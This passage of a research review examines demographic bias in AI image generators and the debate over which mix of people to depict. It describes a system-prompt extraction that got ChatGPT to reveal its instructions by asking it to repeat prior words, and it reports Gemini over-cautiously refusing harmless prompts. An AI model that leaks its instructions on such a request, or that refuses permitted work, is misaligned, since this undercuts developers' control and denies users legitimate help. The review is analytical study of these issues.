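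Kim and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the empty prompt, which seems to lean towards women in both models. Under the idealised rule, that lean could produce more men. Suppose that a model draws 60% women with no prompt and 55% women for "a journalist" at strength 1. The word "journalist" shifts the output towards men, and guidance exaggerates that shift. At strength 3, the share of women would fall to 45%.

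To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the representation of the empty prompt towards men and changed nothing else in the model. In FLUX.2, the difference between the average shifts towards men and towards women narrowed from 8.2 to 4.7 points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause. They could not establish why the empty prompt leans towards women, since neither model's training data is public. They suggest that developers may have rebalanced the data or the training objective. If so, an attempt to include more women could have made images of some occupations more male at the settings people use.

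The effect on race was less predictable. In Stable Diffusion 3, stronger guidance increased the majority racial group's share of images of authors but reduced it for singers and scientists. For photographers, two groups' shares rose.

Other sampling settings can also affect bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained models fixed and varied the guidance, the number of denoising steps and the amount of fresh noise added during sampling. They tested Stable Diffusion and small models trained on deliberately biased images, and found that such settings could reduce or amplify the bias. They had expected extra randomness to help a model reach rarer combinations, such as a female surgeon.

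### Tuning to what people like

After the main training, developers can tune a generator to produce images that people prefer. They show people several images for the same prompt, record their choices, and train a reward model to score images by predicting those choices. They then train the generator to produce images that score higher. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the highest-scoring of several finished images. If the scores favour some groups, any of these uses could change who appears in the images.

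Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested this with three fast open generators in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026). They searched for starting noise that made the prompt "A photo of a doctor" produce a person from a chosen group, such as Asian women. They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward model's score, without changing the generator or the prompt.

After the researchers raised the images' scores on a reward model called HPS, 89.2% of the images that had shown non-white people showed white people. The figure was 76.1% for another reward model, ImageReward, and 36.2% for CLIP used as a scorer. The great majority of images of white people still showed white people. Raising the ImageReward score also changed more than 39% of the images of women into images of men. When the researchers lowered the score instead, most images of non-white people kept their perceived race.

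Part of the change may have come from the starting noise. The team had to search for unusual noise to get an Asian woman from a neutral prompt, so almost any adjustment might push the image back towards the model's default. That does not easily explain why HPS and CLIP had such different effects, or why lowering the score had a different effect from raising it.

The researchers also used reward models to score sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest even for prompts such as "dishonest", so they were not simply linking white people with good qualities. Reward models tended to score women higher in jobs that employ more women. But they also favoured men in a substantial number of mostly female jobs, and did not similarly favour women in mostly male jobs.

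In another test, where prompts named the person's race and gender, raising scores from PickScore increased the share of images flagged as unsafe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous users of a web app.

Reward models may also score attractive faces higher. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), scores from PickScore and three other preference models correlated with the attractiveness of the face. ImageReward was less affected, perhaps because the instructions to its human raters put less weight on personal taste. Yet ImageReward was one of the two models that most strongly favoured white people in Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests, so reducing a model's preference for attractive faces would not necessarily remove its racial preference.

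Neither study compares an image generator before and after preference tuning. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) comes closer, but it studies video generators. It looks for gender and ethnic preferences in the human choices, then in the reward models trained on them, and examines how tuning shapes the final model. For images, Seshadri and colleagues measured slightly less gender amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.5 than in version 1.4, even though 1.5 had more training on pictures selected for their aesthetic quality. This is only slight evidence against the idea that preference tuning enlarges the skew, because training on attractive pictures is a different process from tuning to a reward model. The extra training may also have affected race or age, which they did not measure.

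### Language models that fill in the prompt

In many recent generators, the language model that interprets the prompt follows built-in instructions called a system prompt. Developers might use these to make it add details about colour, quantity or composition, but it may also add a gender or race, even if they never intended that. Deliberate instructions to vary the people shown are a separate matter.

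In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four generators that use a language model in this way, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use only conventional text encoders. They wrote 1,024 prompts and generated ten images per prompt with each model. They then scored the results from 0 to 1 by how far they were from equal shares by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The generators with a language model had higher average scores for every kind of prompt, from "A botanist" to long descriptions. They also followed the prompts more closely.

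The two groups of models differ in training data and in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that the language model caused the extra skew. A better test is to remove the system prompt from the same model. That lowered the average score only from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5, and SANA 1.5's gender score rose from 0.906 to 0.916. The system prompt therefore accounts for little of the total skew in these two models, although the language model may still add bias without the prompt.

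Park and colleagues also converted the language model's internal representation of neutral prompts back into text. This text often mentioned a gender, but much less often without the system prompt. The demographics in the text matched those in the generated images 64% of the time. Some matches would happen by chance. If the text described men 70% of the time and the images independently showed men 70% of the time, they would agree on gender in 58% of cases.

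Naming a single attribute in the prompt, such as gender, also increased the skew in the remaining attributes. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. A language model that expands "engineer" into "female engineer" could therefore reduce the gender skew but worsen the racial skew.

### Features that carry gender and race

*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that demographic differences can emerge during denoising, before the picture is finished. Researchers have therefore looked inside the generator for the activity that determines a depicted person's gender or race. Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because one may respond to several unrelated things. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a common solution,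 a second network called a sparse autoencoder, which translates the generator's activity into a larger set of features. Only a few features are active at once, so each is more likely to represent one thing.

*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses separated features of this kind in a method called DiffLens. DiffLens scores each feature by how strongly a small change to it would push the image towards a class such as "male" or "female", then keeps the highest-scoring features. Several features can influence perceived gender through different characteristics, such as hairstyle, so a model may not have a single feature that controls it.

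These methods can show where a model represents gender, which is useful for anyone who wants to edit those features. But they can't tell us whether the model copied or enlarged a skew, because even a model that reproduced its training data perfectly would need some internal way to represent whether a person looks male or female.

### Open and closed models

The best evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion, where researchers could examine both the training data and the model. For gender and occupation, these models mostly copied the skew in the training photographs whose captions resembled the prompt, and enlarged it by a few percentage points. Researchers can vary the guidance in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 and measure its effect, but without the training data they cannot calculate how far the skew in the output departs from the skew in the data.

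Closed products are even harder to test, because an outsider usually cannot turn off guidance, remove the system prompt or obtain the version from before preference tuning. Similar mechanisms may well operate in them. Guidance-like methods have spread beyond diffusion models, as Pfrommer and colleagues point out, so even a token-based generator might use one. But outsiders can only guess how much each mechanism contributes in ChatGPT or Gemini.

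*EmergencyBias* reports an overall bias score of 37.1 for Alibaba's open Qwen-Image-2512 and 23.7 for its closed Qwen-Image-2. The closed model may have had more balanced data, different tuning, weaker guidance or a system that rewrites prompts, and the scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

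## What harm do skewed images do, and whom should a model depict instead?

Thousands of pictures of male chief executives could change what people believe about who does the job, and perhaps whom they hire, even if no single picture is misleading on its own. Researchers have tested this effect on beliefs by showing people skewed images and measuring their judgements afterwards.

### Experiments on viewers

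One of the strongest experiments used search results rather than AI images. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. One group looked up 22 occupations on Google Images and uploaded a description of each, while another did the same using text from Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants rated which gender they most associated with each occupation.

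The image group's gender associations averaged 0.06 higher than those of either other group, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). The text and control groups barely differed. Associations for some jobs shifted much more than the average. Participants rated "model" at −0.32 after finding text and −0.62 after finding images, on a scale where −1 is entirely female.

Participants gave these ratings right after each search, so they are weak evidence about lasting beliefs. The team also used an Implicit Association Test to measure how strongly participants linked men with science. Three days later, only the image group still showed more implicit bias than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues treat this result as suggestive, because scores on the test were less stable across their studies than the direct ratings.

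*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* reports a similar effect for age in a later experiment with 459 people. Online images show women as younger than men in the same occupations, although US census data show no systematic age gap. Searching for such images strengthened the same bias in participants' beliefs.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. The 100 participants in their experiment first looked at sets of six real faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Each set contained a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. Participants then saw the generated managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

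Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the AI images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The images therefore increased how often participants chose the white man by about 7 percentage points relative to the control group. Glickman and Sharot replicated the result with a slightly different task, but they measured the effect only immediately after exposure.

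Balanced images can shift beliefs too. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered survey experiments with US residents. Participants saw six generated images and then estimated a percentage, such as the share of US accountants who are men. Compared with people who saw no images, those who saw six male accountants gave higher estimates, and those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. The same pattern held for beards and head coverings in pictures of Middle Eastern people. For race, six images of white chefs, dietitians or journalists had no significant effect, but a set with one white person and five people of other races lowered the estimated white share.

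Telling participants that the pictures came from AI rather than an artist made no significant difference, so an "AI-generated" label is unlikely to prevent the effect. The design may exaggerate the effect, though, because participants had to describe the people in each picture before making their estimate. This drew attention to the attribute in question and may have helped them guess the expected answer. AlDahoul and colleagues also describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate of the share of journalists who are white isn't necessarily more accurate.

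Stereotypes may also be easier to strengthen than to weaken. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people chose character traits for unfamiliar faces, first alone and then with written suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Suggestions that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, while those that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias but influenced people less readily. If the same holds for images, a balanced generator would only partly undo the effect of a skewed one.

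### From judgements to hiring

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* reports the experiment closest to a hiring decision, though it tested attractiveness rather than demographic skew. The researchers asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer-service job. Depending on their group, participants saw some profiles with real faces, retouched faces or AI faces. Earlier raters had found these AI faces very attractive. Every group also assessed the same 12 real candidates.

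People who had seen the AI faces advanced 72.5% of the 12 candidates to an interview, while people who had seen only real faces advanced 77.4%. The first group also rated the candidates as slightly less trustworthy. Retouched faces had no such effect. The experiment covered one job and one session, and the AI faces differed from the real ones in polish and demographic mix as well as attractiveness. It shows that generated faces can affect how people judge real applicants, but it doesn't show that ordinary output does.

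None of these experiments shows that a skewed image generator has kept anyone from being hired. Showing that would require following real recruiters, who see generated images among many other pictures and have a candidate's record in front of them. Their exposure would be more diluted than in an experiment but could continue for years. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and a biased AI's influence on them grew over the session. They called 50.7% of the groups "more sad" in the first block of trials with the AI and 61.4% in the last. But that AI gave its own answer to every question, which influences people more directly than a picture in an advertisement does.

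The evidence is therefore good for small, immediate changes in judgement, thin for lasting changes, and indirect for effects on hiring. This evidence matters less to anyone who, like Corvi and colleagues, considers the output itself harmful.

### When generated images become training data

Generated images posted online can end up in the web data used to train later models. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) considers this inevitable because such images are increasingly hard to tell from photographs. Models that train repeatedly on generated material can lose variety. *Technohybridism* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Shumailov and colleagues that the rare cases in the original data disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid this collapse by keeping the real data and adding generated data to it.

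Suppose women make up 20% of the chief executives in real photographs, and each new model draws 5 percentage points fewer women than its training data contains. If each model's pictures replaced all the training data for the next, the share of women in the data would fall to 15%, then 10%, then 5%. If real photographs always made up three-quarters of the data, the share would settle at about 18%. If models matched the share in their data on average, it would not decline.

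Direct tests on images give mixed results. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced 20% to 100% of the pictures in Google Conceptual Captions with Stable Diffusion images made from the same captions. They trained a CLIP-type model on each version and tested captioning models. As the proportion of generated images rose, biases involving gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone increased in some tests and decreased in others.

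Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original photographs may already have contained much the same bias, so the replacements added little. Stable Diffusion also drew many faces too badly for a model to learn much about gender or age from them. Newer generators draw faces far better, so this second reason probably applies less to them. The experiment covered only one round of replacement, with under 3 million images, and did not train a new image generator.

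*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) gives a clearer warning from language models. Models trained repeatedly on their own text developed larger demographic disparities while a standard measure of text prediction was still improving, so a developer who watched only for falling quality would have missed the change. It is unknown whether this happens in commercial image generators. *Model Collapse* (2026) reports that collapse has so far appeared mainly in experiments.

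### Five possible targets for "a CEO"

Whether a model overrepresents or underrepresents a group can depend on the target. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* reports that 69% of AI-generated ophthalmologists were men, slightly below the 73% in the US workforce but far above an equal split.

The prompt "a CEO" shows how much the choice of target matters. Gupta and Brown use US labour statistics for 2023, in which women were 31% of chief executives. The table compares this target with four others, assuming that the model makes each image independently. The local figure of 15% is hypothetical. The table uses FLUX.1-dev as the uncorrected model because Sufian and colleagues found that 97% of the chief executives it depicted were men.

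| Target | Chance that one image shows a woman | Sets of four with no women | User outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the US workforce | 31% | 23% | Gets the US mix |
| Equal shares | 50% | 6% | Gets the same equal mix |
| Match the user's country | 15% | 52% | Gets the local mix |
| Let the user choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Can choose a local mix if figures exist |
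| Leave the model alone | 3% | 89% | Gets the model's default |

A target of 31% women applies to all the images that users receive from a prompt, so a user who asks for one picture cannot tell which target the developer chose. A set of four can show 25% or 50% women, but not 31%. A system that planned its sets could include one woman in 76% of them and two in the other 24%, which averages 31% and avoids sets of four men. If the target were equal shares, the system could put two women in every set.

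### Match the workforce

The argument for 31% starts from the experiments on viewers. If people treat pictures as evidence about the world, an accurate mix is the least likely to mislead them. Anyone can check the mix against a published figure, and the developer doesn't have to decide what society ought to look like.

Matching real-world proportions also has some public support. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) surveyed 719 US adults, chosen to represent the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants estimated the share of men in six groups, including CEOs, firefighters, nurses and thieves. For one of the groups, each participant then saw 11 pictures of ten people, with zero to ten women, and judged which mix was appropriate for AI images. The mix they preferred was usually close to the one they believed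 was real.

CEOs fit that conclusion less well than firefighters do. On average, participants thought that 80% of CEOs were men but wanted the images to show about 66%. Only 5% chose an equal split, but 64% chose more women than they believed there were. Some of that difference may be noise, because participants answered in steps of ten percentage points and may have forgotten their earlier estimates. Still, they preferred about 34% women on average, close to the 31% in the labour statistics, so many of them may have been asking for something near reality without knowing it.

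One objection is that the 31% reflects decades in which companies passed women over, and a model that reproduces it makes the result look normal. The figure also depends on which executives are counted. Richter and colleagues note that women are only about 10% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. If a model matched that share, a set of four images would show only men about two-thirds of the time.

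The objection is stronger for prompts about crime or poverty. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) argue that arrest and poverty statistics are unsuitable targets for prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime", because they reflect systemic factors such as policing patterns. A generator that matched arrest statistics would present the effects of policing patterns as what suspects typically look like.

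Supporters can accept this exception and still defend the target for jobs. Depicting the workforce accurately doesn't endorse how it came about, and hiding the imbalance may make it harder to discuss. Meeting the target would also be a large improvement on present models, since 31% is about ten times the share of women that FLUX.1-dev draws.

### Give groups equal shares

A developer can aim for equal shares without labour statistics. The same target applies to "a happy person" and "a CEO", and it doesn't depend on whether the developer counts all companies or only the Fortune 500. The moral argument for equal shares is that the role of CEO is open to anyone, so the prompt "a CEO" gives no reason to prefer a man. On this view, the past discrimination that explains why most CEOs are men doesn't justify depicting another man.

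This target could also mislead people. In the experiments that support it, AlDahoul and colleagues' balanced images lowered people's estimates of how many men do a job, so a generator that always showed equal numbers of men and women might persuade some viewers that women already run half of all companies. That could weaken the case for removing the remaining barriers. Someone preparing a presentation on the shortage of female executives would also get misleading illustrations.

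One could reply that a stock picture of a CEO isn't meant as a statistic, and that anyone who wants to show the real workforce can say so in the prompt. This is persuasive for one illustration on a company website but weaker for a model's output as a whole, because viewers drew conclusions from just six pictures even when nobody told them the mix was representative.

Equal shares are also harder to define for race than for gender. With six racial categories, each group gets about 17% of the images, but if a developer splits "Asian" into East, South and Southeast Asian, the combined share of those groups rises from about 17% to 38%. With an equal-shares target, developers don't have to choose a reference population, but someone still has to choose the list of categories.

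Some people would go further and temporarily show more women than men, to counter the usual picture. In the survey, 16% of the participants asked about CEOs chose a mix with a majority of women. A campaign to encourage girls to go into business might reasonably use such a mix. As a general default, it would mislead in the same way as equal shares, but to a greater degree.

### Match the user's locality

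The 31% figure describes only the United States. A user in Kenya or Japan who types "a CEO" has no particular reason to want images that match the American workforce, and may find that every generated office and face looks foreign. Localisation seems especially attractive for clothes, buildings and ethnicity, because a single global default does not match most countries.

Localising images is difficult because the system has to know where the user is and whether that matters. A designer in Berlin may be making a brochure for a client in Nairobi. The system can't learn this from an internet address, and collecting more information about the user creates a privacy problem. The language of the prompt is also a poor guide, since a prompt in Spanish or English could come from dozens of countries. Developers can't assume that the model will localise by itself either, because Wei and colleagues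 found that prompting Chinese models in Chinese often failed to produce a Chinese population.

Localising images can also reproduce a country's greater exclusion of some groups. In the hypothetical country where women are 15% of chief executives, more than half the sets of four images of chief executives would show only men, so women there would see fewer role models because they already had fewer opportunities. Members of an ethnic minority might likewise almost never appear.

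A developer could avoid some of these problems by localising only when the prompt or the conversation names a place. "A CEO in Nairobi" gives the system enough information without tracking anyone. The developer could also localise the setting and ethnicity but keep a fixed target for gender. That would mix principles, and the developer would need to justify treating gender differently, for example by arguing that local custom shouldn't decide whether women appear in positions of power.

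### Let the user choose

Each target suits some purposes and not others, so users could choose the one that fits theirs. A teacher might want images that reflect the present workforce, a recruiter might want an equal mix, and a novelist might want one particular woman. Nizam and Davis propose a system that lets users select equal shares, US or global statistics, or a mix of their own. They don't claim that any of these is correct. They want the system to make its target explicit so that others can dispute it and check whether the images match.

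Offering a menu of options is the most respectful approach for users who have a view, but many people will type "a CEO" and accept whatever comes back, so the developer must still choose a default. Nizam and Davis also had to choose one for their experiments, which use global statistics unless otherwise specified and equal shares of skin tones where no suitable figures exist.

Users could also choose to exclude people, for example by setting the share of Black executives to zero for a whole advertising campaign, a risk that Nizam and Davis acknowledge. Users can already do much the same by writing "a white CEO" every time, so a menu would mainly make it easier. A developer could limit the worst uses, but would then need rules for telling a prejudiced choice from a legitimate one, such as one made for a film set in a particular community.

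### Leave the model alone

Some people would prefer that developers not adjust demographics at all. On this view, a company that chooses the right share of female CEOs is imposing its politics on millions of users, while the learned distribution at least comes from pictures that many people made and published. Richter and colleagues describe a distinction by Evans and colleagues between truthful AI systems, whose output matches the world, and honest ones, whose output reflects what they have learned. In these terms, an unadjusted generator may be untruthful about CEOs but honest about its training. Adjustments can also go wrong, as Google's did when Gemini put people of colour in German uniforms from the Second World War.

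No distribution of images is untouched by developers, who decide which web pages to collect, which captions to trust and how much guidance to apply. Even OpenAI's filter for violent and sexual images had the side effect of making a test model depict almost all CEOs as men.

The defaults also vary by developer. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared 400 images of hospital executives from each of three products. Men appeared in 86.5% of DALL-E's images, 69.5% of Midjourney's and 50.3% of Imagen's. Leaving the defaults alone would therefore mean keeping mostly men in DALL-E's images and near equality in Imagen's.

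Defenders can reply that a company should avoid a deliberate demographic policy even if it can't avoid demographic side effects. That distinction is reasonable while the developer doesn't know about the effect. Once the developer has counted the images and seen that 97% of the CEOs depicted are men, releasing the model unchanged is also a decision about whom to depict.

Leaving the model alone has the weakest case of the five options for this prompt. Under the others, women would make up 31%, 50% or some local share of the CEOs, all well above what several current models produce. A developer could therefore make a substantial correction before choosing among these targets.

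### When the prompt fixes the context

None of these targets should apply when the prompt already determines who belongs in the picture. If a user asks for the CEO of a named company in 1955, the image should resemble the person who held that job. A request for a meeting of American chief executives in 1955 doesn't name individuals, but it does specify the period, so the model should use the demographic mix of 1955 rather than the 31% from 2023 or an equal split.

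According to Richter and colleagues, the difference is that when a request is historically specific, verifiable facts make some depictions accurate and others inaccurate. Someone who asks for a generic picture of a CEO may not expect a woman, but a CEO can be a woman. A picture of a soldier from a persecuted minority in a Nazi uniform misrepresents who served the regime and whom it killed, and the researchers call such images morally repellent as well as inaccurate.

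The rule has to apply to each attribute separately, because context rarely determines all of them. "A member of a women's football team" specifies gender but leaves ethnicity and age open, so a demographic target could still apply to those. Applying the rule to historical prompts also requires evidence about the period, since a model's default for the past may come from films and paintings that left out people who were there. If the user explicitly asks for an alternative history, such as a 1955 boardroom run entirely by women, the system should follow the request.

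## What happens when the system rewrites prompts to add diversity?

If a developer decides that half of all generated CEOs should be women, the easiest way to produce them is to change the prompt the image model receives and leave the model itself unchanged.

The system first checks whether the request leaves a person's gender or race open, as "a photo of a firefighter" does and "a portrait of Queen Victoria" doesn't. It then draws the missing attributes at random from a list or has a language model choose them. Finally, it adds them to the prompt, so the image model might receive "a photo of a South Asian woman firefighter" instead of "a photo of a firefighter".

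For a set of four pictures, the system can plan an equal mix by writing "woman" into two prompts and "man" into the other two. Choosing at random for each picture is simpler but leaves some sets with only one gender. Some systems append a general phrase such as "from diverse racial groups" instead of choosing a group for each picture, so the result depends on how the image model interprets the phrase.

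### From DALL·E 2 to ChatGPT

In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (July 2022), OpenAI announced a technique intended to make images reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. OpenAI gave no percentages, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

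The announcement described the technique as operating "at the system level" but did not explain how it worked. Some users concluded that OpenAI was changing their prompts. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a forum post from that month in which someone making storyboards found that their characters' ethnicity changed between images.

Prompt rewriting became an acknowledged part of the product with DALL·E 3 in October 2023. In an early trial, OpenAI had found that the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so it tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe a wider range of people. It then scored several set-ups on how well they followed its guidelines for rewriting. The old instructions scored 60.8 and the new ones 64.0. Having a second language model rewrite the prompt again raised the score to as high as 77.1. Because this extra step would have added delay and complexity,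 OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, which had about a fifth of the improvement achieved in testing.

OpenAI also published some of the rewriter's mistakes. In one, the rewriter added "a middle-aged Filipino man" and "a young white woman" among the potato citizens in a scene of tiny potato kings.

In December 2023, the philosopher Derek Leben got ChatGPT to print its instructions by asking it to repeat all the words above his message. According to *How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (Conitzer and Leben, 2024), the instructions required ChatGPT to state every person's descent and gender and to use all descents with "EQUAL probability". They also required it to adjust only human descriptions, perhaps because of cases like the potato kings.

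The instructions gave "Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian, White" as examples of descents. This list names white people twice and leaves out East Asians. If ChatGPT had treated it as complete and followed it exactly, a third of the people would have been white and none East Asian.

A chatbot can misreport its instructions, but other evidence suggests this list was genuine. Popular AI describes a developer who used the DALL·E 3 API in January 2024 to request a picture of a child called Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. Leben's list has the same five groups, with one repeated. By then the rule had disappeared from ChatGPT's instructions, and Conitzer and Leben could not find out why OpenAI had dropped it.

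### The Gemini episode

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo (2024) reported that they also complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to depict white people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the company paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February.

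The next day, Google published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, under the name of Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president (Raghavan, 2024). It described two faults. One was that Gemini added diversity where the context already determined who should appear. Google had tuned it to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

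The other fault was that Gemini had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts entirely because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

These faults need different fixes. Recognising historical prompts could prevent images of Black Nazi soldiers, but the system could still refuse to draw a white veterinarian. Removing such refusals would not by itself correct the historical images.

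Google gave no figures for how often either fault occurred and didn't say whether Gemini rewrote prompts. The "tuning" it mentioned could mean instructions to the chatbot or further training of a model. The episode is therefore strong evidence against adding diversity without checking the context, but weaker evidence about prompt rewriting.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". He promised better launch processes and more testing. Google kept the generation of images of people disabled for about six months. On 28 August 2024, it announced in *New in Gemini* that the feature would return with a new model, Imagen 3. Access was at first limited to English and to subscribers to the Advanced, Business and Enterprise versions. Google mentioned improved evaluation sets and red-teaming,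 in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, but gave no demographic results. Gemini would still not generate images of children or photorealistic, identifiable people.

### Asking for diversity

Researchers were testing general requests for diversity before the Gemini episode. In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) added phrases such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender" to prompts for three open models. They scored each model from 0 (equal numbers of men and women) to 1 (only one gender in each profession).

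The phrase lowered the score for professions from 0.84 to 0.71 in Stable Diffusion and from 0.90 to 0.80 in DALL·E-mini, a small open model that isn't related to OpenAI's products. But a phrase unrelated to gender, "if compassion is the basis of morality", lowered DALL·E-mini's score even more, to 0.71. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from chance or from making the prompt longer.

The phrase could also reverse a bias, as when Stable Diffusion went from generating mostly male police officers to mostly female ones. Its image quality also fell. Out of nine images of professions, human raters judged an average of 8.5 to be good with the original prompt, but only three with the added phrase. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which describes image quality as preserved. Bansal and colleagues caution that they do not recommend the method for practical use.

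Newer models respond more strongly to diversity instructions, but not more reliably. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Raza, Powers and colleagues tested five models on five occupations. They compared a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", with one that added instructions to avoid stereotypes and "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". The table gives the share of women for two of the occupations.

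| Model | CEOs, plain prompt | CEOs, diversity prompt | Software engineers, plain prompt | Software engineers, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Imagen 4 | 50% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Grok-2 replaced one uniform result with its opposite. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo did the same for race, changing its nurses from all white to all Black and its teachers from all white to all Asian.

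The wording of the instruction, which specifies diversity "across the batch", probably explains much of this. A model that generates one picture at a time has no access to the others, so it can't balance them. Instead, each picture may show the kind of person the model associates with the word "diversity".

Raza and colleagues generated only ten images per prompt, so smaller changes, such as DALL·E 3's rise from 70% to 100%, could be due to chance. DALL·E 3 is also a poor baseline because OpenAI may already have been rewriting the plain prompts. Eight of the ten CEOs that DALL·E 3 generated looked Asian before the researchers added anything to the prompt.

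### Specifying the people

Nizam and Davis avoid the batch problem by setting the number of images for each group in advance. Once the user has chosen a target, the system writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the images among the prompts. For 50 images split equally among five groups, it would generate ten from each prompt. If the user wants the target to follow real-world statistics, a language model looks up the figures and records its sources and a confidence score.

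Nizam and Davis tested 30 occupations on Realistic Vision, a model based on Stable Diffusion. When the target was equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, the share of people in high-status jobs who had dark skin rose from under 2% to 30%. The average error, measured as the sum of the squared differences between the actual and target shares, fell from 0.129 to 0.030, where 0 is a perfect match.

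The method also worked on DALL·E 2, a closed model, where the error fell from 0.029 to 0.007. DALL·E 2 started much closer to the target, possibly because of OpenAI's own diversity technique. Realistic Vision had mostly drawn people with darker skin for prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime". With the system, each of the six Fitzpatrick skin types came within two percentage points of an equal share.

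For comparison, Nizam and Davis ran Bansal and colleagues' method on the same model. It produced dark-skinned people in 78% of images of high-status jobs and 93% of images of low-status jobs, and its average error of 0.378 was far higher than with no intervention. They suggest that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so mentioning skin colour in a prompt makes the model generate darker skin. The same kind of asymmetry in captions makes images generated for "doctor" more male than the photographs of doctors are.

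Fixed numbers therefore work much better than a general request, at least for skin tone. Nizam and Davis illustrate the method for gender but don't measure how well it works. The language model could also return wrong statistics, and the system would then match the wrong target.

### Keeping historical pictures accurate

Five months after the Gemini pause, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a request for diversity reduces the historical accuracy of generated images. Each of its 756 cases pairs a group of participants in a historical event with the races or genders in that group. GPT-4o labelled the cases from Wikipedia articles, and two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

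The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for the faces of typical participants, then used FairFace to sort the faces into seven racial categories. When the prompt didn't ask for diversity, DALL·E 3's images showed an average of 1.3 more racial groups than had taken part. When it did, they showed 2.0 or 2.2 more, depending on the wording. The researchers also scored each image on all seven categories, counting a category as correct if the image included a group that took part or left out one that didn't. The share of correct categories fell from 65% to about 56.5% when the prompt asked for diversity.

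Wan and colleagues' main figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the historical mix, is a poor summary because it averages an increase of about 57% for race with one of over 300% for gender, where divergence was very low to begin with. One set of gender results is also identical to the last digit for the two models, probably because of a copying error. The race results are more dependable.

Their remedy has a language model first write down who took part in the event, either from memory or from Wikipedia articles, and add this to the prompt before the image model starts. With Wikipedia, DALL·E 3 got about 69% of the racial categories right, compared with 65% when the prompt didn't ask for diversity. When the language model relied on memory, the figure was 66% with one wording and 61% with the other.

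Telling the language model to "think step by step" recovered most of the lost accuracy for race but little for gender. Its output could correctly state that only men had taken part in an event and still propose adding women.

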